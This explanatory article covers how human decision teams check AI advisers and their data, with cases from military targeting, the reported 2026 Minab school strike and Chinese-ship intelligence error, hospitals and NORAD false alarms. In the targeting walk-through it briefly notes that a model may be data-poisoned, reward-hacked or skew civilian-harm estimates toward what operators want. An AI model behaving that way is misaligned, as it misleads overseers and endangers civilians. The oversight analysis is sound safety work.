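# How human decision teams check AI advisers and their data

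## What does a team need to check when an AI advises it?

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a human team an assessment, a ranking or a recommended action and leaves the decision to the team. Examples include software that marks suspected bleeds on brain scans and military programs that rank possible targets. Advisers draw on data feeds, which are streams or stores of information such as sensor readings, databases, written reports and patient records. The decision team is everyone who shares responsibility for the decision, including the analysts who prepare it, the reviewers and the person who approves it.

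Most of the evidence on how such teams check their advisers comes from military targeting cells, missile-warning centres, hospitals and flight decks. Targeting cells identify and review targets. Missile-warning centres watch for launches and have to tell a real one from a fault. The American warning systems are semi-automated today, and AI could change how they process, verify and present information, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Hospitals use AI to read images and to flag patients in danger. The flight-deck research is older and covers crews working with automation that did not use AI.

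Experts disagree about whether the AI itself belongs to the team. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* allows an AI system to count as a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects because he thinks the metaphor misleads users, and he prefers words like "supertools". Even the National Academies committee says a teammate need not have equal authority or responsibility. Since checking is largely about who answers for the result, it makes sense to count only people as team members.

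### Advising and acting alone

Unlike an AI adviser, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human input once someone has switched it on. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, trace how a mistake by each leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. The same mistake by an adviser causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it, so the team has a chance to check the output first.

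Some systems can either advise a team or act on their own. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. Whether a team has an adviser therefore depends on how the unit has configured the system and under what rules.

Militaries used computers for advice long before modern AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone can redo the calculation. People usually can't do this with a system that has learned from data, because they struggle to follow how it gets from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support", which presumes that the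 system helps. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, have a related worry that the software shapes the choice before a person considers it. If it ranks a thousand sites and an analyst has time to review only twenty, the ranking in effect determines what happens to the other 980.

### From source to decision

Suppose that intelligence analysts want to know which sites in their area to attack first. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a case of this sort, and following it from start to finish shows where errors get in. (Real targeting loops back on itself and runs some of these steps at once, as Blanchard and Bruun point out.)

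A team first needs to check how the data was collected. Satellites photograph hidden vehicles, listeners intercept calls between enemy commanders, and civilians nearby post about unusual troop movements. An enemy can fake a signal, but data can also be wrong without anyone lying, as when a civilian is mistaken. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported that on 9 November 1979 test data got into the live missile-warning system of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command. The alarm woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. He was about to call Carter when the warning turned out to be false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

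Once the data is in storage, it can go out of date, as when a building changes hands or a patient loses weight and the record isn't updated. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was using outdated data when it struck a school in Minab in the 2026 Iran war. Errors can also arise when data is transmitted. GAO's list of remedies after the false missile alerts of 3 and 6 June 1980 included new transmission procedures and better error checks on outgoing messages. In 1985 GAO attributed the false warnings of that period to a faulty 46-cent chip and lax test procedures, and the eventual fix cost more than $16 million.

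Fusion combines the pieces into one picture, and in doing so a person or a program can attach an intercepted call to the wrong building. Fusion can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because three reports that all come from the same call look like three separate sources.

The model uses the fused picture to recommend a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. At this stage, the model itself may be at fault. An enemy may have corrupted its training data. Its trainers may have rewarded slightly the wrong thing, so that it favours targets that are easy to confirm but of little value. It may also skew its estimate of civilian harm towards what the operators would like to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways draw these faults from experiments with leading models and call them plausible in military use, which does not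 mean they have happened there.

In the sketch, an analyst reviews the list, picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The target then prepares to move, so the analyst asks again for options that use only forces already on station. The new option uses a munition with a larger blast radius and comes with a new estimate of civilian harm. Hurry and expectation make the analyst likely to check this option less carefully, since people look less hard at an output that fits what they already believed. In work for a NATO group, cited by the National Academies, Boardman and Butcher list what a person needs for meaningful control: freedom to choose, a way to change what the system does, time to do it, a sufficient grasp of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. The analyst is short of time, at least, because the target is about to move.

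The commander and a legal officer next weigh the chance of the target escaping against the added danger to civilians, and the commander approves or refuses. Their judgement may be sound and the approval still worthless. Someone may have impersonated the commander, or the commander may lack authority for a strike of this size, or the approval may belong to the earlier option with the smaller blast. The request may not even come from a person. An automated agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes steps such as querying databases or sending requests on someone's behalf. Getting US Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with such agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions, reports Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*

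The action comes minutes or hours after the approval, and the situation may have changed by then. Someone assesses the damage afterwards, perhaps with an AI adviser again, and the assessment becomes a stored record for the next decision.

### The four objects of checking

A team needs to check the data, the AI adviser, each recommendation, and the people and agents who handle it. Finding no fault in one of these doesn't rule out faults in the others.

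| What the team checks | The question | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Is the record true, current and unaltered? | Whether the model reads it correctly |
| The adviser | How often is it right on cases like these? | Whether the inputs in this case are true |
| The recommendation | Does evidence from outside the adviser support it? | Whether the next one will be right |
| People and agents | Are they who they claim to be, and may they do this? | Whether what they ask for or approve is right |

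Suppose a model identifies what buildings are for, and testers have found it right 95% of the time when its files are current. One file still lists a building as a barracks, although the army has moved out and a clinic has moved in. The model returns "barracks, 95%". The team could test the model again, confirm that nobody tampered with the file, verify the analyst's login, and confirm that the commander has full authority to approve the strike, and none of these checks would reveal the error.

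The screen still shows 95% confidence when a file is out of date, because nothing in the model's input shows that the file is old. If one file in ten is out of date and every outdated file produces a wrong answer, only 85.5% of answers are right (0.9 × 0.95). The team can find the error only by asking when the file was last confirmed or by looking at the building.

### False alarms, misses and misplaced reliance

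An adviser that watches for something can raise a false alarm or miss a real case. How likely an alarm is to be real depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual figures for breast-cancer screening, the standard example. Of the women screened, 1% have cancer, and mammograms catch 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, the test therefore flags 8 of the 10 who have cancer and 99 of the 990 who don't. Only 8 of the 107 positive results, about 7%, are real, though some physicians have estimated 80%.

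In a trial group of 1,000 women, half of whom have cancer, the same test flags 400 of the 500 who are ill and 50 of the 500 who are well, so 89% of the positives are real. An adviser with excellent trial results can therefore send a clinic mostly false alarms, and a team that reads those results has to ask how common the condition was among the test cases. At a missile-warning centre, the base rate of attacks is close to zero, so any alarm is probably false unless false alarms are even rarer than attacks.

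An AI adviser is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence turn out right. An adviser can be well calibrated in the trial and poorly calibrated in the clinic, again because the base rate differs. Calibration also describes many claims, so a team can't use it to tell whether a particular claim is right.

People add their own errors when they use advice. Psychologists studied this before AI was involved, in experiments where a "judge" receives advice from an "adviser" and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces current measures of reliance on AI back to that work. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish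 both from trust because reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude. For example, a nurse may distrust an alarm system but have to follow it anyway.

To measure over-reliance, Von Felten and colleagues had people answer before they saw the advice, and counted over-reliance only when someone first answered correctly and then switched to the adviser's wrong answer. If the person and the adviser agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. So a high rate of agreement between a team and its adviser is probably the easiest figure for an organisation to collect, but it is poor evidence of whether the team relies too much on the advice.

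Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, when other evidence should prompt doubt. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found both forms in aviation and monitoring tasks without AI, and evidence of the bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Missing what the system fails to flag is arguably harder to guard against, because there is no recommendation to check.

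### Verification, oversight and the human in the loop

Verification means checking a particular input, identity or recommendation against evidence before acting on it. Oversight is the wider arrangement of people, powers and records that lets humans watch, correct and stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates oversight with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews what the tool flags, reads the scan and decides on treatment. Above them, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance. Those two can catch a pattern that no single scan would show, such as the tool missing slightly more bleeds every month, though probably too late to help the patients whose bleeds it has already missed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026)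 wants organisations to define and document their oversight arrangements in every case, and to make them more formal where the risk to people is higher.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and it means something different in each. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision comes out, and on the loop if the decision goes ahead anyway but they can stop or change it. A well-known scale of automation places a system that waits for the operator's approval next to one that gives the operator a short time to veto, but if the operator is asleep, only the second system acts.

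When an AI advises a team, nothing happens until the team decides. Baum and Laux deny that this amounts to oversight, because someone who clicks "approve" on everything is a necessary part of the process but checks nothing. They reserve the word "overseer" for a person with the preparation and position to monitor the process from outside and intervene. Gaube and colleagues use a looser definition, counting a radiologist who corrects one patient's AI-written report as real-time oversight. Under either definition, the practical worry is that the only plausible overseer is often the person who already runs the process. Baum and Laux suggest putting an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation, or having the system show the operator where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

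*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that becomes rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows. People cannot approve every action of an automated agent that plans and carries out a long task. They have to monitor for bad actions as they happen or review the agent's actions afterwards, which requires a record.

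Even a person who reviews an AI's advice carefully may add less than it seems. Baum and Laux ask whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgement without the system. A radiologist can look at the mammogram and the patient's history, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an AI-generated overlay will most likely be wrong if the overlay is wrong. A clinician who has worked for a long time with an early-warning system may come to think about danger in terms of its models, even when overruling it.

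## What went wrong with AI-assisted intelligence in the 2026 Iran war?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. US military databases still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site. That spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst's intelligence report, produced with the help of a chatbot, wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program.

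By late September 2026 the Pentagon had published no findings on Minab and had not commented on the ship. Most of what the public knows comes from a few news organisations, chiefly CNN, the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, and from officials who spoke to them anonymously. Other outlets repeated those stories, so ten articles about the ship may all trace back to one source.

### The Maven Smart System and its databases

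The US military uses the Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir, to follow a battlefield and plan strikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference on 12 March. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other material on enemy positions into one picture. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generated options for that unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Planners click and drag inside a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

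Official records of what each building is are kept elsewhere, mainly in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. MIDB dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its content by hand. Its planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is more automated but years behind schedule, and GAO pointed to long-standing deficiencies as early as 2020. These details come from a Los Angeles Times investigation, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises.

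MIDB is "authoritative" in the sense that planners develop targets from it, whatever other files contain. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Old entries were a problem well before the Iran war. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. So a planner using Maven could see a missile launcher that a drone photographed minutes ago next to a building whose description nobody has updated in a decade.

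### The strike on the Minab school

The missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school at around 10:45 a.m., according to the provincial governor, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Counts of the dead differ. UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12, Air Force Times reports. Iranian state media counted 168 children alone, plus 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported at least 175 deaths, and The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed.

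The American government has not formally accepted responsibility. In late June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us", and added that missiles had been flying all over the place. The evidence strongly suggests otherwise. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), which carries an Associated Press reconstruction, reports that at least one US missile struck the school. Other reports identify the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

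The intended target was a Revolutionary Guard naval base less than 100 yards away. The school building was once inside the base's perimeter. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016. CNN also reported that images from 2013 show one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school. Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media. In an image from December 2025, many people appear to be playing in the yard, according to a summary of CNN's report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. This is the best-established part of the story because outsiders can check it against images and web pages.

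According to the Los Angeles Times, an American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but nobody had linked that tool to the target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. One of CNN's sources described a separate surveillance tool that had also picked up the changes. This may not be independent confirmation, because the two newsrooms may have spoken to the same people, and the note itself is not public. If the account is right, someone made the necessary check seven years before the strike but recorded the result in a file that the planners didn't use.

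The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should have shown the wall and the separate entrance, which were there by 2016, so its age doesn't fully explain the mistake. A reviewer who looks at one image of a walled yard beside a naval base, with a file that labels the whole site as military, has little reason to doubt the file. The change becomes obvious only when someone compares images from different years. Military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a comparison.

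CNN's most serious allegation, published on 7 July, is that senior commanders knew their information was old. Three anonymous sources said that commanders bypassed warnings to re-verify targets for the sake of "expediency". According to Xinhua's summary, both MIDB and MARS carried clear notices that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. In the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards, Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts were short of time, so they first updated the "high-level" targets, the mobile ones such as missile launchers and aircraft that most directly threatened American forces. When the war began, many lower-priority entries were still out of date, some by ten years.

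That order made some sense, because a launcher can move within the hour and can fire at American troops. But it left until last the fixed sites whose use might have changed, and an old entry for one of those can easily be wrong about whether civilians are there. Besides checking everything or striking anyway, commanders could have postponed the targets whose entries nobody had had time to update, since a fixed site such as a naval base would still have been there a week later.

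Nobody has published the warnings or named the commanders who ignored them, so it is unclear how common the warnings were. If the Minab entry was one of a few with a warning, somebody ignored a specific reason to doubt it. If nearly every Iranian target carried the same warning, planners learned only that much of their list was old, and the warning gave them no particular reason to check the school. Xinhua's summary fits the second possibility better but doesn't confirm it.

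Target vetting might still have caught the error. This is a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, and under US doctrine it is optional. CENTCOM did review targets before the operation, but it remains unclear whether anyone started the vetting process for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early AI program, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. (The law of war has its own requirements here, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats the apparent failure to verify as a central legal issue.)

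### An inquiry without published findings

The military assesses the results of a strike in stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Both took place within a week of the Minab strike and supported reports that it was American. In the next stage, analysts, generally from the DIA, study all the available intelligence to work out what happened. This review is standard, but months after the strike, leaders had held off on ordering it, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

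The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* gives two explanations for the delay from CNN's sources, and both could be true. According to one, the DIA review could not run at the same time as a separate investigation by a general from outside CENTCOM. According to the other, the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were upset with the agency's leadership, and its director lost the job.

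The general's investigation began in March, and CENTCOM received the findings in April. An official told CNN that the further delay came from the need to examine layers of mistakes going back years. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Even within the military, according to CNN's sources, CENTCOM let only a few officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, even though commanders who could have used that information were still launching strikes on Iran.

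### Did AI contribute to the Minab strike?

More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven or other AI had helped to identify the school as a target. Hegseth's office had already referred reporters with similar questions to CENTCOM, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

Early reports drew attention to Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to The Decoder, Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* contradicts those early reports, saying that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. None of these accounts establishes whether Maven itself recommended the school site.

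Maven could have contributed even if the error was human. The software could have recommended the site because the database listed it as military, and officers could then have approved the recommendation without updating the entry. In that case, Maven would have worked as designed and passed on an error people left in the database.

Whether the strike would have happened without AI remains in dispute, but the case that it would have is fairly strong. An old entry can mislead a planner using a paper map just as easily, and people were responsible for the lost note, the unrevised record and the bypassed warnings.

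The main argument that AI played a part concerns the number of targets. Maven made it possible for US forces to hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). With slower tools, planners might have prepared a shorter list, which might not have included a low-priority site with an old file. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues more broadly that even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence, it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers exercise judgement.

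The evidence that outdated data was the immediate cause is much stronger than the evidence for either view of AI's role. The planning records could probably narrow the dispute, because they might show when the site entered the target list, whether a person or Maven put it there, whether the screen displayed the age of the entry, and whether anyone opened the underlying file. AI plausibly made the strike more likely by increasing the number of targets, but without those records nobody outside the military can say by how much.

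### The Chinese ship

CNN reported the second case on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, part of the US special forces, had intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

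The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the format seems to have made the error more persuasive. Someone reading a chatbot's answer may well question the source of its claim about the cargo, but in a conventional report the same claim looks as if an analyst has already checked it. Officials discovered the use of AI only when they examined the report more closely, which suggests that it wasn't plainly marked.

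Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military had made plans to intercept the vessel. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement of the danger, but an American boarding of a Chinese ship could have provoked retaliation.

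Few details are available about how the error was discovered, and one retelling gets them wrong. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. In the passage of CNN's story quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the analyst wrote the report, and officials "dug deeper" shortly before the planned operation. CNN's account does not explain why they did. It may have been a routine review, or one officer may have found the claim odd. A routine review would probably catch the next false report too, but a lucky suspicion might not. One interception also does not show how many similar reports went through unnoticed.

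It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying and gave no destination. The chatbot might have invented the components, misread a real item on the manifest, or connected a genuine intercept to the wrong ship. An analyst could catch an invention by asking for the source of the claim, a misreading by going back to the manifest, and a mistaken connection by checking which ship the intercept was about.

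Keating thinks the episode looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but the public facts don't quite establish it, since nobody has said what other evidence the analyst had or whether the analyst tried to check the answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, puts less of the blame on AI. She told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of the sources.

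The same thing could happen in many other offices. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to give the Pentagon's three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models at every level of classification. The Pentagon's principles call for AI that is traceable, reliable and governable. But according to CNN, different parts of the military and the intelligence community use different tools under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. An officer who receives a report from another command therefore can't assume that its author checked an AI-generated claim in any particular way.

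### What changed after Minab, and what did not

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. CENTCOM has added more open-source intelligence, which could include website and social media posts like the Minab school's. It has also strengthened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

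These changes address the right problem. Some targeting experts had told the Los Angeles Times that a program could compare target files with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check might well have caught the mismatch at Minab between "naval facility" in the target file and "elementary school" on a public map. It would help less with a clinic or shelter that doesn't appear online, because Maven can't flag an old entry that nothing contradicts.

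Someone also needs the time and authority to act on a flag. If CNN's sources are right, the databases already contained warnings before the war, and commanders went ahead despite them. If the next campaign brings the same pressure for targets, more warnings won't help much unless the new procedures stop a strike until someone has resolved the doubt. The supply of reviewers is another limit. Shanahan said that targeting withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the jobs.

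The reported changes to Maven concern strike targets, so it isn't clear that they would have stopped the report on the Chinese ship. The analyst in that case used a chatbot to interpret a manifest and then to write up the answer. Catching that error would have required a rule for marking AI-generated claims and tracing them to their sources, whichever tool the analyst used.

Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags an outdated entry, a planner can take the building off that day's list, but another planner who opens the file later, perhaps with a different tool, will see the old description until someone updates the official record. In 2019 an analyst's correction reportedly reached only one unconnected tool, and a flag in Maven could also fail to reach the official record.

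## How can a team tell whether a data feed is sound?

A team needs to check whether the data in a feed is current, which the Minab record was not, and also whether it comes from the claimed source, whether it has been altered, and whether it is true. Time stamps and expiry rules deal with age, provenance records with origin, and digital signatures with alteration and partly with origin. A message can be recent, authentic and unaltered and still be wrong. Only comparison with an independent source can help show whether the data is true, and that check usually takes the most effort.

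### Age, origin and alteration

A time stamp helps only if the team knows what it dates. A building's record may show when the building was observed, when someone entered the data, and when the record was last edited. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a street name today, the last-edit date changes to today, even if nobody has looked at the building for ten years. A planner needs the date when someone last checked the record against the building.

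An expiry rule sets how long an entry stays usable after that date. A launcher's position might expire within the hour, and a building's use after some months. Short limits take a lot of labour. Suppose a database lists 10,000 buildings and each takes half an hour to recheck. With a one-year limit, staff have to recheck 40 buildings every working day, which occupies two or three analysts. A one-month limit would need about 30 analysts. If the organisation has only three and still sets the limit at a month, most entries will be expired at any given time and people will learn to ignore the warning. It is probably safer to set a longer limit that staff can meet and to block the use of expired entries.

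Live feeds also go stale, for example when a camera freezes and its last picture stays on the screen. A common safeguard is for the sender to transmit constantly, using filler messages when it has nothing to report, so that a gap reveals a broken link. NORAD did this on its lines to other command posts, and in June 1980 a fault in the filler messages produced two false alarms.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and what people or programs did to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes an ambitious version that runs from the source data through retrieval, inference and recommendation to the action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between automated agents. Even a simpler record lets an analyst see that three reports rest on the same intercepted call and count them once. But anyone who can edit a provenance record can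 falsify it, so the record itself needs protection.

Digital signatures provide some evidence that a data feed is sound. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the message, called a hash, and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. The recipient's software checks the signature with a matching public key. If a single character of the message has changed since signing, the check fails.

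A valid signature therefore shows that someone or something with the secret key signed exactly this message. It doesn't show that the message is true. A badly calibrated sensor can sign its wrong readings, and an honest informant can sign a false rumour. Nor does it show that the message is new, because an enemy can record a signed message and send it again next week, unless the signed part includes a time or a serial number that the recipient checks. And if someone has stolen the key, the signature doesn't even establish who sent the message. (How to verify the people and agents who hold keys is a separate problem.)

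### Grading the source and the information

Intelligence services have a much older method for information they can't check directly. They rate the source with a letter and the information with a number. NATO's standard for intelligence reports sets out the letters, as Dragos records in *STANAG 2511*, and *Admiralty Scale*, a version for software, lists both the letters and the numbers.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
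|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a grade, not that there is reason to disbelieve. A stranger who walks into an embassy with a story that other sources confirm gets F1, and an informant with a long good record who reports something far-fetched gets A5. Grading the source and the information separately keeps analysts from trusting everything a source passes on just because the source has a good reputation.

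The scale has weaknesses that matter more when software reads the reports. A rating of 1 means "confirmed by other sources", but that is meaningful only if those sources didn't copy the original. The labels also have no numerical definitions, so the sources one analyst calls "usually reliable" may be right 70% of the time and another's 95%. And an AI adviser that summarises twenty reports can drop the grades, so readers can't tell a claim from an E5 report from one from an A1 report. A simple remedy is to attach the grade to each claim and show it wherever the claim appears.

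The adviser's own output is harder to grade. Pfaff (2026) contrasts two kinds of output in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph. When a program marks an object as a tank, an operator can check the sensor data, but when a language model assesses what the enemy intends, there is often nothing to compare the assessment with. Such an assessment would often get a 6 on the NATO scale, however good the reports behind it.

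### Two sensors and the arithmetic of a shared fault

Missile warning is the clearest case of checking whether a feed is true, because the system was designed to compare two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and ground radars later track the missile as a solid object. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe this "dual phenomenology" as a fundamental feature of the American system in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

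The arrangement is useful because the sensors fail in different ways. Some natural phenomena give off infrared light much like a missile's. Radar doesn't respond to heat, but it can mistake a falling piece of space debris for a warhead. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo picked up an old rocket body about to fall from orbit and generated a false report of a launch and impact. There was no particular reason for the satellites to make the same mistake at the same moment.

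An example with invented numbers shows how much this helps. Suppose the chance of an attack during any given check is 1 in 100,000. Each sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks when there is no attack. In a billion checks there would be 10,000 attacks. One sensor would detect 9,900 of them and give about a million false alarms, so after one alarm the chance of a real attack is only about 1%.

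If the sensors fail independently, both detect 9,801 of the attacks (99% of 99%), and both give a false alarm about 1,000 times (0.1% of 0.1%). When both sound an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore about 91%.

Now suppose that half of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault that sets off both sensors, such as one in a computer that handles both feeds. That fault alone produces about 500,000 double false alarms, and the chance of attack after two alarms drops to about 2%. The second sensor now adds almost no information, although each sensor is as accurate as before.

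| What the team sees | Real attacks, per billion checks | False alarms, per billion checks | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9,900 | about 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Two alarms, independent faults | 9,801 | about 1,000 | 91% |
| Two alarms, 1% of each sensor's false alarms shared | 9,801 | about 11,000 | 47% |
| Two alarms, 50% of each sensor's false alarms shared | 9,801 | about 500,000 | 2% |

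In the third row, a shared fault that causes only one in a hundred false alarms lowers the figure from 91% to below half. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the fault, because each sensor's own error rate stays the same. To find it, engineers have to trace what the two feeds have in common, including power, software, maintenance staff and the computer that displays them.

The absence of an alarm is also evidence. If one sensor gives an alarm but the other shows nothing, even though it is working and could detect the missiles, the chance of attack falls to about 1 in 10,000. All these results depend on the starting estimate. In a crisis, a commander might put the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000, and a single alarm would raise that to about 50%.

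Two sensors also can't show why a missile was launched. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading towards the United States. The missiles were real, so a second sensor would have confirmed the launch.

### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, test data got into NORAD's live system and showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A good test scenario looks like a real attack, so it is unsurprising that NORAD staff could not immediately tell that this one was false.

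The cross-check worked because some sensor data reached other command posts without passing through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, noticed that the alarm didn't match the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no missiles. Officials judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, but by then the response had already begun. The National Security Archive records that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

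Brown took this as reassurance that people could override computer mistakes. He was right up to a point, but the team had to work out from the sensors what a label on the data should have shown at once. Evidently nothing on the screen marked the missiles as part of a test. The fix was a separate test centre, so that programmers no longer tested software on the live system. GAO expected this to prevent a repeat (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981). It probably addressed the right problem, though nobody established exactly what had happened. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

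NORAD constantly sent a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The false alarms of June 1980 started when a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber crews on any sign of attack, so the crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

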